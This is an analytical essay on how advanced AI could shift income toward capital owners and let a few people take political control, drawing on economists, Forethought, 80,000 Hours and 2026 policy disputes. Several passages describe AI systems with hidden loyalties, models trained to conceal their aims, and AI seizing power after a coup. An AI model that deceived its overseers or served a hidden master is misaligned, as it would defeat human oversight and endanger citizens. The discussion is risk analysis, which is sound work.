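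Jones and Tonetti's account of American growth since 1950 supports the idea that progress depends on automating new tasks. If firms had gone on automating only the tasks that machines already did in 1950, while the machines improved as they actually did, 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 would have been lost. They project that growth will reach only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern, but will explode around 2060 if the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry. The figures are preliminary, and Jones and Tonetti call their measure of past automation "heroic" because they obtained it by querying ChatGPT's Deep Research tool.

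In a talk at Princeton, Jones and Tonetti (2026) described how automation would affect the split of income between labour and capital. If machines eventually do every task, labour's share falls to zero. If people permanently keep some tasks, the capital share falls to zero, because machine work becomes so plentiful that it is almost worthless. In their baseline, human tasks dwindle but never disappear, and the capital share stays near one third. A small difference in how many tasks people keep therefore leads to opposite results.

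Computing has so far followed the reassuring pattern. Patel cites a finding by Jones that the share of the economy spent on computing has fallen, even though the number of transistors has grown at least a trillionfold. But Patel also notes that Nvidia's H100 AI chip costs more to rent now than three years ago, although far more computing power is available. Smarter models have made each chip more useful. If that continues, computing could take a growing share of income.

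Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) agrees that weak links limit growth but expects those after 2030 to be mostly things like energy. A few jobs, such as caring for people with dementia, may be hard to automate, but a company can expand its factories without them. This is a serious problem for Jones and Tonetti's argument, because a task protects wages only if the growing part of the economy has to buy it.

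*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models a similar distinction. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or feeding people, has to expand for the economy to keep growing, while supplementary work, which may include crafts, hospitality and customer support, does not. Once AI can do everything and computing power keeps growing, machines eventually share or take over all the bottleneck work. People may keep some supplementary work to themselves because automating it isn't worth the computing power.

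In this model, average wages are higher than before AGI, because a person's work saves computing power that has other uses. But no worker can earn more than a machine would cost to do the same work. If copying an hour of a waiter's work costs $30 in computing, the waiter's pay can't rise above $30 an hour, however rich the restaurant's customers become. The economy keeps growing while wages stay under this ceiling, so labour's share of income shrinks towards zero.

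Owners of capital might not take almost all income for a while. Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at about 10^21 operations a second and a human brain's at 10^16 to 10^18. On the lower figure, eight billion brains have about 80,000 times the capacity of all today's computers. That comparison overstates workers' safety, since answering a customer's email takes far less than a brain's full capacity. Restrepo also assumes that the computation needed for each kind of work eventually settles at a fixed level, but it is still falling quickly. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the fall at about two-thirds a year. At that rate, the waiter's $30 ceiling would drop to $10 after one year and about $3 after two if the price of computing power stayed the same. Wages could therefore fall painfully even if they are high in the long run.

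### Whether people would pay for a human

Some work might keep its value simply because a person does it. In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson argues that people will still want human company, human art and human podcasts. He also points to farming, which employed 81% of Americans in 1810 and about 1% two centuries later. The displaced workers moved into jobs that nobody in 1810 could have imagined.

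Alex Imas, director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, gave Patel some experimental support. Participants bid real money for an art print and offered much more if a person had made it than if AI had. When the print was one of 500 copies, offers for the AI version stayed the same, but offers for the human version were much lower, apparently because it no longer connected participants with the artist. Imas thinks such a preference could support many ordinary jobs. For example, AI might do a doctor's paperwork and diagnosis while patients pay extra to hear the result from a person.

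Trammell replied with the example of an economist in Mongolia around 1400, who might have thought that machines could one day supply horses, yoghurt and tents but that only people could sing. The economist might have predicted that people would soon have enough horses and tents and would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented thousands of other things to buy, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending. Trammell expects the same to happen again, although he says it could go either way. Patel added that money would flow out of a human service economy, because baristas would spend their wages on machine-made goods and the machines wouldn't buy coffee in return.

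Labour's share of income would then roughly equal the share of all spending that goes on human work. If people spent a tenth of their income on human care, teaching and performance, labour's share could not fall much below 10%, which is less than a fifth of today's figure. A large rise in the capital share therefore seems likely if AI can do most work cheaply, but a rise all the way to 100% is much less certain. Households that live on wages could be in trouble long before the capital share got that high.

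### Who would receive the income

If income flows to capital, its distribution depends on who owns the capital. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. According to Trammell and Patel, the US Gini is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income went to capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, income would become as unequal as wealth. The highest income Gini recorded for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

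In practice, richer and poorer people own different mixes of assets. About half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is in property, usually their own homes. Trammell and Patel expect ordinary houses to earn their owners little in an automated economy, because houses don't help produce chips or robots and the very rich won't compete to buy them. Land might become valuable eventually, but the price of a median American house would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana, so most of that price is for the building and its closeness to other people.

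Company shares would probably gain more, and their ownership is much more concentrated. The table uses 2023 figures. Its last column divides each group's share of the stock by its share of households.

| Households, ranked by wealth | Share of publicly traded stock | Average holding, compared with the national average |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 54% | 54 times |
| Next 9% | 39% | 4.3 times |
| Next 40% | 6% | 0.15 times |
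| Bottom 50% | 1% | 0.02 times |

The average household in the top 1% holds about 2,700 times as much stock as the average household in the bottom half. Even if everyone within each group held the same amount, the Gini coefficient for stock ownership would be 0.9, so the true figure is probably well above that. In 2022, 42% of Americans owned no stock.

Many of the fastest-growing companies are private. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19% now, which Trammell and Patel attribute mainly to the growing importance of technology and other assets that outsiders find hard to value. Someone with $500 to invest can't send experts to examine a start-up's software, as a large investor can. AI might help small investors by making such companies easier to value or small savings easier to pool. They can already own part of some private companies by buying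 shares in public ones, such as Microsoft, which owns part of OpenAI. AI developers may not keep most of the gains anyway. Trammell and Patel note that the railways mostly enriched people who bought and sold the goods that trains carried.

### How the gap could keep growing

The rich have historically saved a larger share of their income than other people, and they can earn higher returns. Saving alone can make a large difference. Suppose two families start with $1 million each and earn 10% a year, but one reinvests everything while the other spends half of what it earns. After fifty years, the first has about $117 million and the second about $11.5 million. In the past, accumulation on this scale across the whole economy would have lowered returns and raised wages, but that correction would no longer work under full automation.

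Newcomers would also find it harder to overtake people with old fortunes. Today a founder with a good idea can become richer than an heir, but if AI starts the new companies, they will belong to whoever owns the AI. Young people now catch up with their parents by earning wages and saving. Without wages, their wealth would depend on how much their parents had and passed on. A family that spent its fortune would have almost no way to earn it back. Trammell and Patel expect poor countries to stop catching up with rich ones for much the same reason.

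They conclude that inequality would grow without limit unless governments worldwide taxed capital heavily and progressively. Albrecht objects that workers would bear much of the cost. If savers insist on a certain return after tax, they will respond to a tax by saving less until pre-tax returns rise enough to compensate them. Firms then have fewer machines per worker, and wages fall. A worldwide tax would stop owners from moving their capital abroad, but they could still spend their money instead of saving it. Albrecht adds that the easier capital is to build and move, the faster it grows when untaxed and shrinks when taxed.

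The harm from a tax that slows investment depends on timing. While most people live on wages, such a tax could hurt those it is meant to help. Once wages are a negligible part of income, they have little to lose from it. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the economy in this scenario would be so large that a very small tax could keep everyone alive in great comfort. Albrecht mainly cares about workers' living standards, while Trammell and Patel want to limit inequality itself, so a policy could easily succeed by one standard and fail by the other.

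### Whether the owners could keep it

Even in a world where machines can supply every material want, low prices are no help to someone with no income, and food still needs land and energy. This is a reply to Thompson, who asks why anyone in such a world would need to own robots. Mowshowitz makes a similar point against those who would leave everything to the market, arguing that someone with neither a valuable skill nor capital would starve unless others shared with them. He would not mind other people owning galaxies if he were safe and comfortable, but he warns that great wealth tends to turn into political power.

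Thompson also doubts that AI could become so capable and still be under human control and subject to the property laws of 2025. He expects ideas about property to change a lot as goods become abundant. This doubt is reasonable for a forecast about the next century, but less useful for the next ten or twenty years, when courts may still enforce today's property rights while wages are already falling.

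Mowshowitz agrees that extreme inequality follows from Trammell and Patel's premises, but he lists several that they leave unstated. These require humans to survive, remain the main owners of capital, and make sensible decisions about it even though AI can outthink them. They also require governments or someone else to enforce property rights over unlimited wealth. He argues that if AI systems could own property, those pursuing profit would soon own nearly everything. Jan Kulveit, whose objection Mowshowitz endorses, expects the human share of capital to fall to roughly zero.

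These objections weaken the prediction that today's richest families will own most of the future's wealth, but people without capital would be no better off if AI systems owned it instead. The objections also imply that buying shares protects people only if human owners keep control and governments respect their claims.

### What the latest figures show

*Productivity and Costs* (2026), a release from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), puts the American labour share at 53.0% of output in the business sector outside farming for the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. BLS is due to revise the figure on 8 December. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) uses a different measure, based on Commerce Department data for the whole economy. It reports that 2026 is on track to be the first year since 1929 in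 which workers receive less than half of national income.

Most of the decline came before modern AI. Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, gives the BLS figure as 66.2% at the end of 1960 and mostly 54 to 57% since 2010. So at least nine of the thirteen points lost since 1960 had gone before useful chatbots were available. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, dates the start of the fall to 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026).

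The labour share has fallen modestly in the past year. FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), from a public database of economic statistics, shows it 1.6% lower in the third quarter than a year before, a fall of just under one percentage point. At that pace it would take about 43 years to halve, though the pace could increase if AI is causing the fall.

Small movements may not mean anything, because BLS revises its figures. BLS's *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (2026) gave a figure below the latest one, but BLS now calls 53.0% the lowest on record, so its autumn revision must have raised the earlier number. There are larger doubts too. Imas told Patel that, according to one paper, the labour share has not fallen once the accounting rules are held constant. The statistics also compare pay with output before subtracting depreciation. If companies buy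 more chips that wear out or become obsolete quickly, labour's share can fall without shareholders getting any richer.

BLS reports that hourly pay, adjusted for consumer prices, still rose by 1.0% over the year to the third quarter, while output per hour rose by 2.1%. Neither number isolates AI's effect on pay. Pay could be rising more slowly than productivity because AI is starting to replace labour while making the economy more productive, or because of other causes, such as weaker bargaining power or a temporary rise in profits.

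Employment data show little sign of mass replacement so far. Imas noted that the share of Americans of prime working age who have jobs is close to its 2000 peak. Barr said in early 2026 that there was little evidence of AI raising unemployment, investingLive reported. Individual companies can differ from this overall picture, however. *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (Benjamin Jones, 2026) describes how the payments company Block announced a cut from 10,000 staff to fewer than 6,000, citing AI tools. But an executive's explanation for job cuts is weak evidence, because blaming AI sounds better to investors than admitting to earlier overhiring.

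Steady employment can also hide falling pay. When American telephone companies automated their switchboards between 1920 and 1940, the operators mostly found other work, but at lower wages. Imas thinks a slow decline like this may be politically worse than a sudden crisis, because a jump in unemployment of two or three percentage points would force governments to act. To detect a slow decline, economists would need to follow displaced workers into their next jobs and measure how much customers will pay to keep a human involved. Imas says data on both are poor.

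## Judging whether a small group could take political control

Falling wages would do far less harm if people could count on their governments to tax the owners of capital and share out the proceeds. Governments might not do this if they no longer needed ordinary people, or if a few people had taken them over. Citizens could lose their influence gradually, without anyone breaking a law, or quickly, if a leader or a company executive used AI to seize power.

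### Why governments look after their citizens

Laine's essay gave three reasons why states have treated people better over the past few centuries. Moral ideas changed after the Enlightenment, societies became rich enough to help the poor, and states gained from having free, educated and prosperous citizens. A feudal ruler could do well by extracting wealth from illiterate peasants and spending it on wars with neighbours, but an industrial state did better with skilled workers, efficient markets and a middle class that bought things.

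Labour-replacing AI would make it more affordable for the state to help its citizens, but it would remove most of what the state gained from doing so. Citizens could no longer threaten to strike, or promise that money spent on them now would make the country stronger in ten years. A state enriched by AI could easily pay everyone a comfortable income, so Laine worries less about hunger than about people depending on the state's benevolence, with little to bargain with if it ran out.

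Drago and Laine call this the intelligence curse, after the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with mixed economies. A government funded by oil can pay its bills without educating anyone beyond the few people needed to export it. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would be in a similar position. Even if parents still wanted human teachers, the state would have less reason to fund schools, because educated children would no longer grow up to pay the taxes that fund them.

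Drago and Laine suggest that the intelligence curse is taking hold if rich countries' budgets become more like those of oil states, with AI companies in place of oil. In 2022, taxes on companies made up 11.5% of the average rich country's state revenue. Norway gets about 30% of its revenue from oil, and Saudi Arabia about 75%.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) adds two more ties between a state and its people. One is the security forces. A government can't badly mistreat the population its soldiers and police come from, because those soldiers and police might overthrow it, stand aside while others do, or refuse an order. The other is the law, which human officials and judges apply with some discretion. AI could weaken both ties while also replacing citizens' taxes.

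Citizens could lose control of their government without anyone planning it. A tax office adopts AI because it is cheaper than clerks, and an army adopts it because a rival army has. Rulers may also like AI officials because they take no bribes and build no following of their own. Kulveit and colleagues accept that the early results could be good, with less crime, less petty corruption and better public services. Elections would continue, but ministers would increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing law means. In the milder outcome, which they call relative disempowerment, people live well but can no longer steer their government. In the worse one, the state treats people as a nuisance and governs them by laws they can't follow without AI.

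Kulveit and colleagues argue that the state and the economy influence each other. Voters might hope to use the state to correct the economy, for example by taxing AI companies to replace lost wages, but companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of the profit on lobbying, as the tobacco industry did for decades. People who rely on the state for income would also be hurt more by losing control of it.

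This account gives more support to the claim that most people would lose control than to the claim that a few would gain it, because Kulveit and colleagues think power could pass to the AI systems themselves. The process it describes would also take time, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while most police officers and judges were still human, the ties would be weaker but not broken, and voters would have years to respond.

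### Whether oil states are a fair comparison

Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned slightly over $8,000 per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been ruled by one autocrat since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Neither ruler needed the people's taxes, so dependence on taxes can't explain the difference. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine cite, think rulers weigh the threats to their own survival, and that a credible danger of revolt pushed Oman and other Gulf monarchies to build welfare states.

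Evidence that oil harms democracy is weaker than the phrase "resource curse" implies. Smith and Waldner review five decades of research in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*. Most published studies do find harm, but they define and measure it in different ways, and much of the earliest work used poor measures of oil wealth. Since the early 1980s, Latin America's oil producers have become democratic, while those in the Middle East have stayed autocratic. Most African producers made some progress towards democracy, then stalled or slipped back. Southeast Asian producers split between new democracies and lasting dictatorships.

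Smith and Waldner conclude that any political resource curse is largely confined to the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Even there, the evidence disappears when they correct for survivorship bias, which arises when researchers can observe only the cases that lasted. In some countries, oil may have helped new democracies become established. The economist Paul Krugman, who calls the resource curse "familiar though controversial", notes that most discussion of it has been about small or poor nations. The countries that lead in AI are neither small nor poor.

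Existing institutions seem to matter a lot. When Norway found oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with a capable civil service and a critical press. It put the money into a fund now worth over $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine cite a study which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but states that were already strong democracies did not. They also warn that few countries are as well governed as Norway was.

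Oil states therefore give little support to the idea that a government which doesn't need its citizens' taxes is bound to neglect them. But they are a mild test, because oil removes only the need for taxes. Oil runs out, so rulers have some reason to develop other industries. Even the richest oil monarch needs people to serve as guards, soldiers and officials, and no government has yet been able to do without its people entirely.

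Citizens have one advantage here that they lack in an oil state, at least for a while. An oil state can sell its oil abroad even if its own people have no money, but AI companies sell largely to businesses whose customers are ordinary people, so a collapse in household incomes would hurt the companies too. Drago and Laine expect this advantage to be temporary, because the owners of an automated economy could trade chips, energy and land among themselves.

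### How a few people could seize power quickly

A dictator today needs soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy running. Mature democracies almost never have military coups, partly because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect their comrades to do the same. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this protection, so that a small group, or even one person, could take over a country without persuading anyone to help, and they identify three risk factors.

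An institution might replace its staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to its leader, even if nobody plans to abuse them. Suppose an army buys combat robots in a hurry because a rival is threatening war. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, asks that the robots follow orders, and the makers train them to obey both the head of state and the law without settling which comes first. Some of these robots would carry out an illegal order.

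Good intentions may not prevent this. A head of state has legitimate authority, and few generals want weapons that can refuse orders. It is also hard to specify what an AI system should do in a constitutional crisis, when a president and a court each insist that the other is breaking the law. The system has to obey orders reliably enough to be useful in a war, but still refuse to help with a coup.

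The second danger is a hidden loyalty, where an AI system appears to work for its institution but secretly serves someone else. In demonstrations, researchers have already trained models to conceal their aims, though in 2025 Forethought described the deception as basic and easy to discover. At that time, hiding a loyalty in a prominent model would also have taken so much technical work that colleagues would probably have noticed. If AI did that work, there would be fewer colleagues to notice, and a compromised system could pass its loyalty on to the systems it helped to build.

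Whether anyone could detect a loyalty hidden in an AI model is an open question. Detection methods will improve too, and Forethought do not assume that hiding a loyalty will always be easier than finding one. They worry more that auditors may have weaker AI than the company they are auditing, or too little access to its models and training data.

Exclusive access to the strongest systems is dangerous even if no army or ministry uses AI. Groups with equally capable AI can keep one another in check, but if one group's AI is much better, the others may not even know what it can do. Companies already choose not to release some models, and stricter limits on access to dangerous ones might not apply to a chief executive or a head of state. As AI took over the companies' research, fewer of their employees would need access.

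Forethought estimates that if AI becomes as efficient as the human brain by 2030, a leading company could run one to ten billion copies of its AI. Each copy could work about five times as many hours as a person, so together they could do the work of 5 to 50 billion people. Even the lower figure exceeds the world's human workforce.

Each factor makes the others worse. For example, an executive with sole access to the best AI could use it to plant loyalties in AI systems that nobody else could find, and a system with a hidden loyalty could give everyone else bad advice. A monopoly on AI would make a coup easier, but the argument does not require one. It does require AI far more capable than any that existed when the report appeared in April 2025. Openly or secretly loyal systems matter most once armies and governments depend on them, so how widely armies let machines act without human soldiers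 is a better warning sign than any test of intelligence.

Fear of the AI itself might also deter some people from attempting a coup. 80,000 Hours notes that if people doubt that AI reliably pursues the goals its makers intended, a leader planning a coup has to consider that the AI might turn against them. Forethought is less reassured by this, because a leader might wrongly believe that the AI was loyal. The coup could then succeed, and the AI could take power afterwards.

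### Whether people would notice in time

In a hypothetical scenario from 80,000 Hours, a US president proposes to block a merger between two giant AI companies. A government council consults its economic models, which run on AI from one of the two companies and forecast economic collapse if the merger fails. Voters ask their own AI assistants, most of which come from the same two companies, and get persuasive arguments that the merger serves the national interest, and the president's proposal is quietly dropped.

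Secrecy would make it easier for a small group to take political control. Companies and officials who want more power have reasons to hide their actions, and some information about advanced AI may be hard to publish without helping thieves or foreign rivals. Rapid AI progress would make secrecy more effective. A legislature that takes two years to hold hearings and pass a law can cope with a product that changes every ten years, but it would struggle if the most powerful systems changed every few months.

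An adviser can also be biased without anyone intending it. If a company trains its assistant on examples that portray the company favourably, millions of users may receive slightly slanted advice on how to regulate that company. Deliberate persuasion could go further. 80,000 Hours imagine a separate lobbying campaign for every member of Congress, tailored to that member's views and backed by money and AI help with re-election.

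How well any of this would work is uncertain. 80,000 Hours calls it the least studied part of the problem and thinks it probably couldn't concentrate power to an extreme degree by itself. People may already be fairly good at resisting persuasion, and AI may not be much more persuasive than a skilled human campaigner. The same technology can also help the public. A local newspaper with two reporters could use AI to read every contract the council has signed. That helps only if the reporters can trust the AI, which they can check more easily if they can ask models from several competing developers the same question.

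### Why such control might last

Dictatorships usually end because the ruler dies, allies defect, the population rises up or a foreign power intervenes. AI could make each of these less likely to end a regime. 80,000 Hours argue that strikes and uprisings would lose their force, and that a government run by AI systems could go on pursuing a ruler's aims after the ruler's death. Forethought point out that even the allies who helped with the coup would be at risk, because the new ruler could replace them with AI too.

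If AI started the new companies, fewer self-made founders would be powerful enough to worry the establishment. Laine thinks politics might stay more open, since people may still insist on human politicians, but campaigns could favour those who can afford the best AI.

The role of foreign powers is the least certain part of this argument. China's AI developers are only months behind America's, so a usurper in either country would face a well-armed rival unless they controlled the whole world. Permanent control would also require AI systems to keep the same loyalties through many generations of upgrades. Nobody has shown that this is possible, and a ruler who got it wrong might not be able to try again.

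Much repression serves to keep rulers in power, so a completely secure ruler might be kinder than one who was struggling to survive. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that such a ruler would have less reason to jail critics, but does not find this very reassuring, because the ruler would also have no reason to keep a promise once it became inconvenient.

### Reasons to expect power to stay spread out

States already support many people who do no paid work. Pensioners and severely disabled people cannot threaten to strike, and most will never repay in taxes what the state spends on them. Rich democracies support them anyway because they vote, other voters love them, and most people think it is right.

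This is good evidence that people don't have to be individually productive to be looked after, but weaker evidence about a country where hardly anyone is productive. Pensioners' votes matter because human officials count them and human judges and police enforce the result. Workers also support pensions partly because they expect to receive them later. Laine regards equal votes as the best thing in citizens' favour but adds that only about 13% of the world's people live in liberal democracies.

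Great wealth would help, because even slight generosity could then provide a lot. Laine calculated that American billionaires would have to become about 70,000 times richer, or double their wealth 16 times, before 1% of it could give everyone on Earth the equivalent of $500,000. That is out of reach at ordinary rates of growth but would not take long if the economy doubled every few months. The recipients would be comfortable but would have no more say than before.

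People who can't withhold their work may still be able to cause disruption by blocking roads, refusing to cooperate or revolting, and cheap drones and open-weight AI might give small groups more force. Oman's welfare state suggests that a ruler who fears unrest will pay to prevent it. Drago and Laine answer that rulers can take such concessions back, and that AI surveillance could reveal almost every serious threat in advance. Nobody knows whether AI will help rulers more than rebels. Either way, disruption is a poor substitute for a vote, because a frightened government may respond with repression instead of concessions.

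The most convincing reply is that many people and organisations would lose from a takeover, and they have power now, while armies and courts still depend on humans. They include voters, judges, generals, journalists, rival companies and foreign governments. Most of today's rich and powerful people would lose too, since only a few could end up in charge. Forethought adds that nobody can be sure of being among the winners, so even leaders have reason to support safeguards.

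But they would have to notice the danger and act together. Some of them might instead try to take control first because they fear a rival will, and 80,000 Hours worries that merely publicising the risk could set off such attempts.

The slow route seems more likely than a coup because it needs no conspirators and could result from thousands of sensible-looking decisions to save money or keep up with a rival. A coup requires more things to go wrong, including a leader willing to attempt it, but would leave far less time to respond. People could use existing institutions to obstruct either route, provided they act before machines have replaced most of the staff.

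### Whether some centralisation is the lesser evil

Spreading AI widely has dangers of its own. With no competitor to beat, a lone developer could take its time over safety. If only one organisation had access to dangerous capabilities, fewer people could use AI to help make a biological weapon. And if one country held all the power, great powers could not go to war with one another. 80,000 Hours take these arguments for centralising AI seriously, partly because they consider a takeover by AI at least as pressing a problem as a takeover by people. By 2025, a commission advising the US Congress had called for a Manhattan Project for AI.

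But most of these benefits come only after the race is over. Merging America's developers into a single project would not stop China's developers from racing against it. 80,000 Hours point out that the prospect of one permanent winner could make the race more reckless, since nobody would want to come second. They also think that regulation, international agreements and better safety research could reduce the same dangers without putting anyone in sole charge. Some measures help with both problems. For example, an audit for hidden loyalties might also reveal that an AI system has harmful aims of its own.

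In *All Watched Over* (2026), the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who works on AI safety, argues that governments have long cited threats to justify taking away freedoms, and that some of those threats were real. There were Soviet spies in America during the McCarthy era, and the intelligence agencies whose mass surveillance Edward Snowden exposed were also pursuing real terrorists. Barak thinks that in hindsight the loss of liberty was not worth it. He also doubts that a group that centralised AI for everyone's good would later give up control, and compares this to bloody revolutions, which often end in authoritarian rule.

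History can't settle how much central control AI's dangers justify, because neither the spies McCarthy hunted nor the terrorists targeted by the surveillance Snowden exposed could have killed as many people as an engineered pandemic might. There is a strong case for restricting access to a few especially dangerous capabilities. Giving one organisation control of the best AI for every purpose would need much more justification, and Forethought recommend avoiding a single central project unless nothing else would reduce the other risks. 80,000 Hours are unsure whether concentrating power would increase or reduce those risks overall.

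### What the disputes of 2026 revealed

Company power and state power are separate dangers, and two disputes between Anthropic and the US government in 2026 showed how they can collide.

The first was about military use. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) follows the court's account of how it began. Anthropic's terms barred using its AI model Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January, Pete Hegseth, the secretary in charge of the Pentagon, told the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept similar terms, and it refused. In early March he declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and the department ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

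On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider, arguing that the decision leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) considers a rehearing likely and counts three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

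Both sides could say they were resisting concentrated power. Anthropic's unelected executives were setting limits on what an elected government's armed forces could do, and an army that depends on one company's AI is vulnerable to that company's later decisions. On the other hand, "any lawful use" lets the government make the first judgment about what is lawful. A supplier's refusal can limit a leader's power, as soldiers do when they hesitate over an order. That check disappears if the government can punish the supplier and buy from someone more compliant.

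The second dispute was about who may release a powerful model. In April, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had exceptional hacking abilities. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to let the government vet their most advanced models for up to a month before release. The order called this vetting voluntary and ruled out any licensing requirement. Ten days later, the government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic took both models offline (ABC News, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026).

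Anthropic said the government had not specified its security concerns. A senior official blamed the export restrictions on the company's "recklessness" in dealing with vulnerabilities (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). The restrictions ended on 30 June, after 18 days and a Commerce Department review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

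Other companies took notice, and on 26 June OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request. It waited until July for approval to release the model widely. The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the voluntary scheme had become compulsory in practice. The think tank, a firm critic of the administration, concedes that the action over Mythos may have been legitimate and objects mainly to the secrecy. According to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), the administration finished the scheme's rules in August without publishing them, and in October it was still unclear which models they covered.

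Secret rules would make favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress imagines a president giving one party early access to the best AI before an election, or holding back one company's model while a competitor the president's family had invested in went ahead. Nobody has shown that either happened, but Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, also warned that the June order rested on broad executive discretion and was meant to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability to the courts.

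Leaving the decision to the companies would not remove the problem, because a few executives would then decide whether to release a model that could break into hospitals and banks or keep it for their own use. Anthropic itself said that the government "should have the ability to block unsafe deployments" if it acted under a clear and fair law. 80,000 Hours had warned more generally that oversight that makes it harder for a company to seize power can make it easier for officials to do so. Taking power from AI companies therefore makes a takeover less likely only if courts, legislators and the public can still restrain the officials who receive it.

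## Deciding what savings can cover, and how much to save

A household can decide how much of this month's pay to save, but not who controls frontier AI or whether courts restrain the officials who regulate it. Whether saving more is worthwhile depends on how the future turns out. The extra money might feed a family that no longer earns wages, be lost, or make no difference to people who already have plenty.

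### What a saved dollar would be worth

Savings are no use if AI kills their owners or takes control of everything, and little use if whoever holds power stops honouring property claims. If AI makes nearly everything cheap and everybody gets a share, savings survive but hardly matter. They matter most if human work has become worthless, the courts still protect property, and public support is thin. If AI changes the economy only slowly, people will need savings for ordinary reasons such as redundancy and old age.

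A simple rule combines these outcomes. For each one, multiply its probability (p) by the chance that the saver can still collect (h), by what the dollar has grown to after inflation (R), and by how much good a dollar does at that point compared with a dollar spent today (u). Then add up the results:

V = Σ (p × h × R × u)

If V is above 1, saving the next dollar does more good than spending it now. The table uses a ten-year horizon. Its numbers are illustrations, not forecasts, and readers can substitute their own.

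| Outcome | p | h | R | u | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death or AI takeover | 10% | 0% | n/a | n/a | 0 |
| Property claims no longer count | 10% | 10% | 2 | 3 | 0.06 |
| Wide abundance | 20% | 90% | 10 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Work worthless, claims honoured, public support thin | 15% | 90% | 3 | 3 | 1.22 |
| Slow change | 45% | 100% | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.50 |

The total is about 1.8, so on these numbers saving is the better choice. In the slow-change row, the dollar earns 5% a year for ten years. In the row with thin public support, it earns 5% a year for five years and then 20% a year for five more, because capital becomes more productive as wages collapse. That row has only a 15% probability but accounts for two-thirds of the total, because it combines good returns with great need.

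The answer is therefore more sensitive to politics than to the risk of death or takeover. If the chance of death or takeover rises from 10% to 40%, and the other outcomes shrink in proportion, V falls by a third, to 1.2. But if the chance of thin public support falls from 15% to 5%, and the chance of wide abundance rises by the same 10 points, V drops to about 1.0 and the household might as well spend the money.

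The rule applies to the next dollar, and u shrinks as savings grow. In the row where wages stop, u could be much more than 3 for a family with no savings. It might be 0.1 for a family that could already live on its investments, which would bring V down to about 0.6.

### Whether there is any point in racing for wealth

Fear of a "permanent underclass" gives people a reason to build wealth quickly, while they can still earn it. In an essay reposted by CuencaHighLife, Sun notes that Americans in the 1960s used "underclass" for factory workers left behind by automation. The newer idea of an underclass worries well-off people who suspect they don't have enough.

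In January 2026, Elon Musk told a podcast audience not to worry about putting money away for retirement in ten or twenty years, because "It won't matter", Fortune reported. In effect, he treats wide abundance as almost certain. In response, a column in Jewish World Review describes a duller possibility, in which AI is useful but disappointing. The data centres would fail to pay off, share prices would fall and stay down for years, and governments would collect less tax while still owing pensions. People would then need savings.

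The blogger Scott Alexander's argument is harder to answer. *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* mocks Silicon Valley's fear that only future oligarchs will live well. Alexander thinks AI will probably bring either annihilation or abundance, with only a "tiny shoreline" of outcomes between them in which oligarchs take over. Even in those outcomes, a small share of the oligarchs' wealth, given to charity, would provide a lot for everyone else. Dario Amodei has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth, so if he ends up owning galaxies, the poor might get a moon each.

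Alexander restated the joke's argument plainly in *Open Thread 415*. If AI never makes human work obsolete, no such underclass will form. If it does, and the economy grows a hundredfold, $25,000 in the stock market today would become $2.5 million. People who had saved nothing could keep their current living standards if charities and governments redistributed 1% of the new wealth, or 0.0001% after millionfold growth. Americans already redistribute about 2% of income through charity and 25% through government.

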